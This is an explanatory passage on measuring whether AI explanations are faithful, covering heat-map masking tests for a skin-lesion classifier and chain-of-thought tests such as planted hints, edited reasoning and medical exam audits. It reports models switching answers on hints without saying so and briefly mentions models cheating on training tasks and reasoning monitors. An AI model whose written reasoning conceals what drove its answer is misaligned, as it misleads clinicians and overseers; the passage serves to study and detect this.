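A faithful map might also fail. Adebayo and colleagues show mathematically that even a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has distinctive gradients at edges, so a map that highlights edges in a scrambled network may be accurate. A faithful map could fail the label test too. A network that memorises random labels for handwritten digits still has to use the strokes to recognise each image, so an accurate map could highlight the strokes whether the network was trained on real or random labels.

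### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Scrambling tests a heat-map method in general. To test the map of one photograph, engineers can mask the pixels the map highlights and run the classifier again. If the map correctly shows which pixels mattered, the classifier's score should fall more than when they mask other pixels.

Suppose the clinic's engineers try this on a second mole, photographed without a ruler, that scores 0.90. They paint the top tenth of the highlighted pixels grey, and the score falls to 0.85. That might look like support for the map. Then they restore the photograph and grey out a random tenth of its pixels instead, and the score falls to 0.84:

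- highlighted pixels: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
- random pixels: 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

So the map did no better than chance at finding pixels that matter. A supplier who reported only the drop to 0.85 would have left out the comparison needed to interpret it. One random mask could be unrepresentative, so the engineers should draw about a hundred. If those masks produce drops from 0.01 to 0.09, the map's drop of 0.05 is unremarkable. If all their drops stay below 0.02, the map has found pixels that matter, although most of the 0.90 remains unexplained.

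The result is evidence against the map but doesn't prove it wrong. The classifier may rely on several signs of melanoma, so hiding one can leave the score high. Hiding random pixels also disrupts the texture of the whole photograph, whereas highlighted pixels tend to form a patch. A fairer comparison hides randomly placed patches of the same size and shape.

The most common objection is that masked images are unlike anything in the training data. No patient has a flat grey square on their skin, so the classifier's response to one may be a poor guide to its response to moles. A dark mask could look like a lesion and raise the score. When Lago and colleagues used perturbations of this kind, they conceded that the resulting loss of accuracy can have several causes. Filling the masked area with realistic skin helps, but the result then depends partly on the program that generates the skin.

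Wang and Wang found that the masking test can fail badly on a standard network for everyday photographs. Masking random pixels lowered the network's scores and accuracy faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM rated highest, so by the test's rules, random numbers were the better explanation. They reasonably rejected that conclusion, since the faster drop more likely came from the scattered damage to the image.

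The reverse procedure removes everything except the highlighted pixels, to test whether those pixels are enough for a high score. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a random mask scored 0.683 on such a test with chest X-rays, above Grad-CAM at 0.594 and below the best method at 0.735. The paper advises caution with the measure because it disagreed with a visual analysis, in which Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused. Caution is sensible, but this disagreement is a poor reason for it, because a map's appearance doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model.

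Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar images. Engineers mask the highlighted pixels in all the images, train a new network on the masked versions, and measure how far accuracy falls compared with random masking. The network is then tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. Wang and Wang note that this requires training a new model for every amount of masking.

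Retraining also makes the result less relevant, because it describes the new networks and not the one in the clinic. If border and colour both indicate melanoma and the original classifier relied on the border, a retrained one can learn colour instead, and accuracy will hold up even though the map was right. The masks can also reveal the answer. A ruler-shaped gap is as good a sign that the clinician was worried as the ruler was. Retraining is therefore better suited to comparing heat-map methods than to checking the explanation of a particular score.

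### Medical evaluations in 2025 and 2026

These tests have been slow to reach medical practice. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to January 2026 and found 14 eligible studies. Five showed only that their explanations looked plausible. Seven measured their explanations on internal data, and two did so across datasets or sites. None tested how the explanations affected the people reading the mammograms.

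In one benchmark, the highest point of the heat map fell inside the radiologist's box in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, and in 30% and 35% for two related methods. The figures barely changed when the researchers counted only the cancers that the classifier had correctly detected, so the classifier's mistakes don't explain the low scores.

An outline of the lesion is the wrong standard for some models. Pesapane and colleagues describe work on a program that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer. When the cancer was less than about a year away, the heat maps concentrated on small areas, as they would for a tumour. When it was more than three years away, they spread across the breast, which fits a model that uses general features such as density. There may be no lesion to outline at that stage, so low overlap wouldn't count against the map.

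Researchers still use heat maps to judge models without checking that the maps are accurate. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* measures how much of the Grad-CAM colour falls inside the brain, and treats a large share outside it as a sign that the classifier has learned the wrong features. This inference holds only if Grad-CAM is accurate for this classifier, and there is reason to doubt its accuracy on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

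Lago and colleagues, who evaluated plausibility and faithfulness separately, compared two methods on 150 synthetic mammograms. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to measure what each contributes to the output, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM was more plausible because its heat maps overlapped better with the lesions. It was also more faithful, since masking the region it rated highest reduced the model's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's region left accuracy largely intact. The same method can do better on both measures when the model does use the lesion.

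One of their illustrations is less convincing. When they masked the highlighted region of an image, the map changed a great deal but the prediction stayed the same. They read the change in the map as a sign of higher faithfulness. It shows that the map responds to the image, but the unchanged prediction counts against the map under the deletion test.

Lago and colleagues point out a further advantage of synthetic images: they can show the same breast with and without a lesion, without any masking. The clinic could get much the same benefit by photographing a mole with and without the ruler. Both photographs would resemble the classifier's training images, and the difference between their scores would show how much the ruler mattered, whatever the heat map highlights.

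## Testing whether written reasoning drives the answer

Unlike a heat map, which can't affect the score it explains, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model writes it first and processes it again while computing the answer. Engineers can test whether it does by rewriting the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also change the question and see whether the reasoning mentions whatever changed the answer.

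### How the text becomes part of the computation

Each piece that a language model adds to its text is a token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process as

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

S_k is the question plus everything the model has written so far, M is one run of the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. Nothing else carries information from one run to the next. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard, loses their memory every ten seconds, and can add one word each time. The person needs the board to solve a long problem, but an onlooker might still misread it, because the person can do several calculations mentally before writing a word and can use private abbreviations.

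Their numerical example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number depends on the earlier ones. A program that extends the list needs every entry, but the entries don't show the formula it uses. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The program would work just as well, but the list would mislead a reader who didn't know about the added 10.

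A chain of thought can therefore be necessary for the answer and still explain it badly. Levy and colleagues show that reasoning text need not be a faithful explanation, but they treat it as settled that it is not one. Its faithfulness still has to be measured for a particular model and task.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set four requirements. The table shows how they apply to the right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm.

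| Requirement | What it asks | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer. | Someone changes "the third side is 13 cm" to "the third side is not 13 cm", and the model still answers 30 cm. |
| Causal dependence | The answer rests on the stated steps. | The prompt contains the wrong line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model answers 32 cm and doesn't mention copying it. |
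| Completeness | The steps include every critical cause. | The model recalls this triangle from its training, but the text presents only a calculation. |
| Soundness | The steps meet standards such as logical correctness. | The text gives the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm without comment. |

Barez and colleagues say all four conditions are necessary, but they also accept that a faithful chain of reasoning may contain the model's own bad logic. If so, soundness can't be a strict requirement.

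### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and interfered with them in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
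- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its own reasoning.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning of the chain. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information, like the Catalan numbers with 10 added.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots. If accuracy rises above its level without reasoning, the model benefits from the extra processing, whatever the text says.

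The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Accuracy on the algebra problems was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it. On the easiest science questions it was 96% either way, so the reasoning was of little use there. But a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on the reasoning. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

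In one example, the model's answer depended on a mistake added to its written reasoning. The question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The correct answer is 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

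Rewording the chains hardly affected accuracy, and the dots gave no benefit, so neither a hidden code nor extra processing alone explained why reasoning helped in this model. This may not hold for other models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which special training taught models to solve problems with the help of meaningless filler.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that the largest model relied less on the text, because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, reasoning that comes after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful.

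An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because models often have several routes to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The deleted step may have accurately described one of the model's routes. If the answer does change, the model may be reacting to how different the edited chain is from anything it would write. The grey patches in the deletion test for heat maps raise the same problem.

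A test can show that the written reasoning drives the answer and still miss a fault in how the model produced that reasoning. Suppose the clinic replaces its classifier with a language model that is given a photograph, writes "the border is irregular" and then answers "melanoma". An engineer changes the sentence to "the border is regular", and the answer becomes "benign". This shows that the sentence drives the answer, but the model may have written the original sentence because of the ruler in the photograph.

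### Adding a hint to the question

Researchers can test whether written reasoning leaves out an influence on the answer by adding an influence themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by reordering the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

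In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added a hint to the prompt that stated an answer, such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

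Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, set out the hint test in two steps. They asked each question with and without a cue and kept only the cases in which the answer switched to the one the cue suggested. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning attributed the switch to the cue. Repeating the cue's words was not enough. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning passed:

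| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours an answer | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square marks an answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument supports an answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| The prompt attributes an answer to the model itself | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the rate was near zero for every model. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Instructing ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly help.

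Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference. Developers of ordinary models often reward the whole response, including the reasoning, for pleasing people, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one mentioning the cue and one not. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that didn't mention the cue 63% to 71% of the time. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for reward systems that outsiders can't inspect.

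Chua and Evans found that random variation and small changes in wording switched 1% to 5% of answers, so they chose cues that mostly switched 10% to 30%. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model first answered correctly, so that a switch is less likely to reflect the model's own errors. Its questions are also open-ended, which makes the hinted answer hard to reach by guessing.

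### A worked example

Suppose engineers give the clinic's language model 100 multiple-choice questions about skin lesions. They then ask each question again, adding a line such as "a senior dermatologist thinks the answer is C" that always names a wrong option.

- Without the hint, the model gives the hinted answer to 12 questions.
- With the hint, it gives the hinted answer to 52, including those 12.
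- Of the 40 answers that switched, 10 come with reasoning that attributes the choice to the dermatologist.

The acknowledgement rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The denominator excludes 12 of the 52 questions because the model chose the hinted answer to them even without the hint, so the hint may not have influenced its answers.

Next, the engineers estimate how many switches happened by chance by asking the questions a second time without the hint. Of the 88 questions that didn't get the hinted answer the first time, 4 get it the second time, so about 4 of the 40 switches were probably due to chance. If none of those 4 mentioned the hint, the rate among the remaining 36 switches is 10 ÷ 36, or 28%. Sampling error matters more than this correction, because with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly lie between about 14% and 40%.

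The engineers should also read the other 48 chains, in which the model resisted the hint. If 12 of those also credit the dermatologist with the choice, the rate is again 25%, and the engineers can't tell from a mention of the hint whether it had an effect. Chua and Evans made a similar check and found that, for most cues, the reasoning models they tested did clearly better than if they had mentioned cues at random.

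A low rate of mentioning the added cause shows that the explanations leave out something known to have changed the model's answers. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the test covers only the cause that the engineers added. For example, a model might report every dermatologist's opinion it was given but never mention a ruler in the image that also affected its answer.

### Judges disagree about what counts as a mention

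Somebody has to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint, and the result depends heavily on who does. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had switched the answer of one of 12 open-weight models. Three automatic classifiers then judged the same texts:

- A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4%.
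- The same search, followed by a panel of three language models for the texts it had not caught, found it in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, where the panel's figure was 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. For another type of hint, they differed by only 2.9 points. The ranking of models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the panel and seventh according to Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, both far above the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues, who used different prompts and another version of the model.

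In a typical disputed text, the model writes roughly that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrived at B. The phrase search classifies this as faithful, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. Sonnet's reading is better for someone who wants to know what produced the answer. The model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so a text that claims an independent analysis probably misreports the cause. The phrase search's looser reading is enough for someone who only needs a warning that the question contained somebody's opinion.

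A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can also be misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports a judge that agreed with manual labels 80% of the time. Yet only 36% of the texts it counted as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. When few texts mention the hint, a judge can agree with most labels by usually answering "no". Buyers should ask for these last two percentages as well as the agreement rate.

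This is strong evidence against the idea that a model has a single faithfulness percentage. The finding that models can be swayed by a hint without mentioning it is much more secure, because even Young's most lenient classifier detected no acknowledgement in about 17% of the cases where the model switched its answer. Large differences between models are also informative when the same judge measures both. The 52-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is wider than any difference between classifiers that Young found for a single model.

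How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on which text is checked. Reasoning models often write a private chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied Young's data, searched both for keywords. Only two models had fairly similar acknowledgment rates in both, and even their rates were about 20 percentage points lower in the answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 99.3% of the time in its private reasoning and 79.9% in its answer. If a hospital's software hides the reasoning, the hospital should test the text its doctors will read.

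### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful reasoning. They argue that a model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any short text has to leave something out. In their hint test of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that accompanied a switched answer did not mention the hint. They then tested those chains in other ways.

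When they replaced a silent chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings. In later runs with two larger models, the figure reached 72% in one setting. They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint and c_h the chain written with it. Then, averaged over questions,

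direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30. Inserting the new chain without the hint instead raises it from 0.10 to 0.45. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so most of the influence comes through a chain that never mentions the hint. In the real experiment that used a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

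These results are good evidence that silent chains often affect the answer, but a chain can do that without being a good explanation. At the clinic, the ruler might lead the model to write "the border is irregular", and that sentence might lead it to answer "melanoma". The ruler's indirect effect through the text would be large, yet a dermatologist reading the sentence would learn nothing about the ruler. The text would be causally relevant but incomplete. An engineer looking for faults or a patient contesting a decision needs to know the omitted cause.

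Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For one small model and the hint giving the professor's opinion, this came close to 90% at k = 16. They took the rise with k as a sign that models omit the hint for lack of room. But the figure rises with k whenever each chain has some fixed chance of mentioning the hint. At 13% per chain, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, though a doctor normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curve stayed nearly flat for two other kinds of hint, but a per-chain chance close to zero would also produce a flat curve.

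Using hint tests as a training target is risky, because rewarding a model for mentioning planted hints may teach it to mention them without making it more open about anything else.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes a different approach, asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient with possible heart disease, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. They paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation of the first and once with it. The score is

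gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors get 80 of 100 cases right without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations have fixed 6 of 20 errors, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

This gain is encouraging, but most of it doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. So explanations from other models provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder was small but consistent across all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

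Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Individual explanations can therefore seriously mislead even when the average is good, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not suit settings that need worst-case guarantees.

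The main results concern explanations addressed to users, some of which the models wrote after answering. The conclusion held when the predictors saw the chains of thought instead. The method also needs cases similar enough to compare, which are easy to get from tables of patient features and harder to get from free text.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models won't follow the hints. That hasn't happened yet with open-weight models. When Young tested his 12 models in February and March 2026, the hints changed about a third of nearly 30,000 answers.

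Researchers can test reasoning about images by removing an object instead of adding a hint. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with thousands of photographs and eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B. It measured how much the answer probabilities shifted when an editing program removed one object, such as a backpack, and whether the explanation mentioned that object. Faithful explanations should mainly mention objects whose removal causes large shifts. The models' explanations often omitted such objects and mentioned others whose removal had little effect.

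Explanations that the models wrote after answering tracked the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, so reasoning written before an answer is not necessarily more faithful. But the experiment used visible reasoning requested in the prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off where possible, so the result may not apply to those modes. For the clinic, the same procedure would mean removing the ruler from each photograph and, when the answer changed, checking whether the reasoning had mentioned the ruler.

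### When the task needs the text

Some researchers hold that written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard problems. As Barez and colleagues describe the argument, if a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are necessary computation and must influence the answer. Results from Lanham and colleagues fit this view. Their model depended most on its written reasoning for algebra, and in a separate addition experiment, models relied on it more for harder sums. By this argument, reasoning that works out a drug dose over several steps deserves more weight than reasoning about a mole that the model could classify without written steps.

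Reasoning that a model must write out to reach its answer can also reveal misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that chains of thought showed models cheating on their training tasks. A monitor can detect cheating from an incomplete account of the computation if that account includes signs of the cheating.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text can omit a cause of that answer. For example, a model may need all ten lines of a dose calculation but start from a figure it took from a colleague's note without mentioning the note. The text may not even contribute to the answer in the way it appears to, since Barez and colleagues also cite models that did about as well after training on random or corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning. The argument holds up only as a claim that the answer depends on the text,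 which has to be checked task by task, and a separate test is needed to check whether the text is complete.

Buyers of the newest proprietary models will find little published evidence of faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review from November, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. According to the review, scores from before and after the final stages of training would show whether that training made the reasoning less faithful. A hospital can ask a supplier for those scores, the judge's instructions, and the number of answers that switched. It can also run its own hint test on questions its doctors ask.

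## Auditing the written reasoning of medical language models

Medical exam questions suit these tests because each has one agreed answer and states the findings that should lead to it. An auditor can remove a finding, reverse it or add a wrong hint, then check whether the answer and the reasoning change as they should. Several teams did this with medical models in 2026, and their results depend heavily on what they changed and where.

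### Removing clues from the question

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, quoting the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They found that only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, and took this as evidence that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones.

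That conclusion is too strong, because Afolabi and colleagues removed the words from the question and not from the chain of thought. In one example, a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. When they blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays for "his bacterial infections", and the hair and blood cells still pointed to the same diagnosis. The infections could have been a real reason for the model's original answer even if it didn't need them to answer after the removal. A stricter test would black out every mention of a finding, then remove several findings together. Afolabi and colleagues accept that single removals give only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

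They also report that removals corrected answers more often than they spoiled them, but this compares rates with very different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. The model had answered 92 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, so an average removal corrected about 0.31 × 8 = 2.5 answers and spoiled about 0.05 × 92 = 4.6, a net loss of about two correct answers.

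Some answers would have changed if the models had simply been asked again. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the same questions repeatedly. On questions it first answered correctly, 20.5% of its later answers were wrong. Larger models probably vary less, but Afolabi and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unknown how much of their 10% to 12% was due to chance.

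### Adding a wrong hint

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", naming a wrong option:

| | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation cited the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

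Claude mentioned the hint about equally often whether or not its answer followed it. The published rates imply mentions in about 41 of the 80 answers that followed the hint and about 10 of the 20 that didn't. Claude therefore looks much more open than the other models, but a doctor could not have judged from a mention whether the hint had affected the answer, although 20 cases is a small sample.

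The models may also have read the line as an instruction from the user, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that obeying it may be unsurprising. They searched for fixed phrases containing the word "hint" in explanations of two to four sentences, so their counts don't measure any private reasoning.

A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer was B in all three worked examples, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the test questions. Similar patterns had misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0.

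MedOmni-45°, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, uses seven kinds of hint. It scores models on how accurate they are, whether they acknowledge the hint, and how well they resist misleading hints. Afolabi and colleagues report that no model tested on the benchmark combined strong performance with strong safety.

### What doctors and lay people rated

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay people rate the models' answers to 30 posts from an online medical forum, on scales from 1 to 5. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for medical accuracy, at 4.03, followed by Claude at 3.65 and Gemini at 3.49. But the lay people trusted all three about equally, with averages from 3.83 to 3.98, and found ChatGPT-5's answers the hardest to understand.

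The paper describes the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians rated logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. These are qualities of the advice and don't show what produced it. The ratings do suggest that patients may not notice differences in quality that are obvious to doctors.

### The Chain-Decoupling Rate

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited both questions and chains of thought, using 14 models and four sets of medical questions. Their main measure comes from the edited questions. Software changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or changed a word for severity, and the model answered again from scratch. The Chain-Decoupling Rate is then

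CDR = P(the reasoning does not mention the edit, and the answer does not change)

One question asked which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the software changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide. The case counts towards the rate because neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. If the model had discussed the chronic disease and still chosen acetazolamide, the case would not have counted.

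For the 11 open-weight models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could examine, the results were:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Reasoning does not mention the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

A word search identified the mentions. Using a language model to identify them by meaning instead gave a rate of 74.3%, so the detection method made little difference overall.

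The 72.9% rate combines harmless omissions with real failures such as the mountain sickness case, where the model described a disease the question no longer asked about. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither saw a clear change in the correct answer, so keeping the answer was often reasonable. If a patient's age played no part in the model's answer, an explanation that omits the age is faithful, although Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should mention the new detail even when the answer stays the same.

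The 98.5% is also weaker evidence than it seems because it includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous. Both clinicians were confident in only 60.4% of cases that the answer hadn't changed. One clinician rated only 54.8% of the edited questions as valid, and the other only 36.5%. The rule for changing ages could turn a 40-year-old man into a "5-year-old man", which a sensible reader might take for a typing error.

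The cases in which the answer changed are better evidence of unfaithfulness. They make up 19.5% of the total, and in 85% of them (16.6 ÷ 19.5) the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Some of these models also changed many answers when the software added an irrelevant sentence, so the new fact may not always have been the cause. Either way, the reader saw no sign of what had changed the answer. In a sample of 75 changed answers, some of them caused by irrelevant sentences, both clinicians judged 10 harmful.

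A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but only because it changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 52.5% of cases, so a buyer should ask for all four figures.

### Two further tests by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues base their argument on two other tests. In one, they damaged the chain of thought by cutting it short, deleting or swapping steps, altering a number or inserting an irrelevant sentence. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero.

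Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, however, because newly correct answers can offset newly incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54% with or without the damage, yet deleting a single step changed 15% of its answers, compared with 3% for inserting an irrelevant sentence. Its reasoning evidently had some influence, although its Chain-Decoupling Rate was 94%. The damage was also mild, since none of the edits introduced a clinical mistake and the model could still read the original question and work out the answer again.

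The other test compared nine models with and without written reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points, in favour of answering directly. This fits the results of a much larger comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 82 of 95 models did worse on clinical text when asked to reason step by step, and stronger models lost less. The nine-model test shows that written reasoning didn't help, but the reasoning did affect the answers of at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 12.1 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

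Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean that the text doesn't drive the answer, which they note is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness. Even so, the word overstates their results for some of the models. But they have good evidence that a clinician can't assume one of these models considered a detail just because it was in the question.

### Models that read scans

When a model answers questions about a scan, editing its written reasoning can change the answer, either because the model uses that reasoning or because it defers to whatever text it receives. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to separate these two causes in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, two small open-weight medical models, using a public set of radiology questions.

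They changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning so that it implied a different answer. For example, changing "the heart is enlarged" to "the heart is not enlarged" should change the answer from yes to no. They gave the model the edited text in two ways. In one, they presented it in the prompt as evidence and told the model to rely only on that. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would go and had the model continue straight to the answer.

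| | Followed the edit when shown as evidence | Followed the edit when placed as its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. Some of MedGemma's response was still deference. It changed 55.9% of its answers when the prompt told it to rely on the evidence and 46.9% when that instruction was removed. It also followed a "senior radiologist's note" slightly more often than the same words from a "medical student". LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference in either comparison. But it changed only 18.4% of its answers when the prompt called the text "your own earlier finding", compared with 38.0% when the label was "evidence", so telling a model that it wrote a text is a poor substitute for putting the text where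 the model's own reasoning would be.

These results look much better for written reasoning than those of Xu and colleagues, but the test was also easier to pass. Every edit was meant to imply a new answer, and the model had to answer without reasoning again. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, so it was often little more than the answer in sentence form. GPT-4o-mini made the edits and determined what they implied, and no clinician checked either step.

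Both models followed the edited detail much less often when it was left or right than their averages suggest. LLaVA-Med did so 17.2% of the time and MedGemma 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% when the detail was whether a finding was present. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, respectively, but mistaking the side can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

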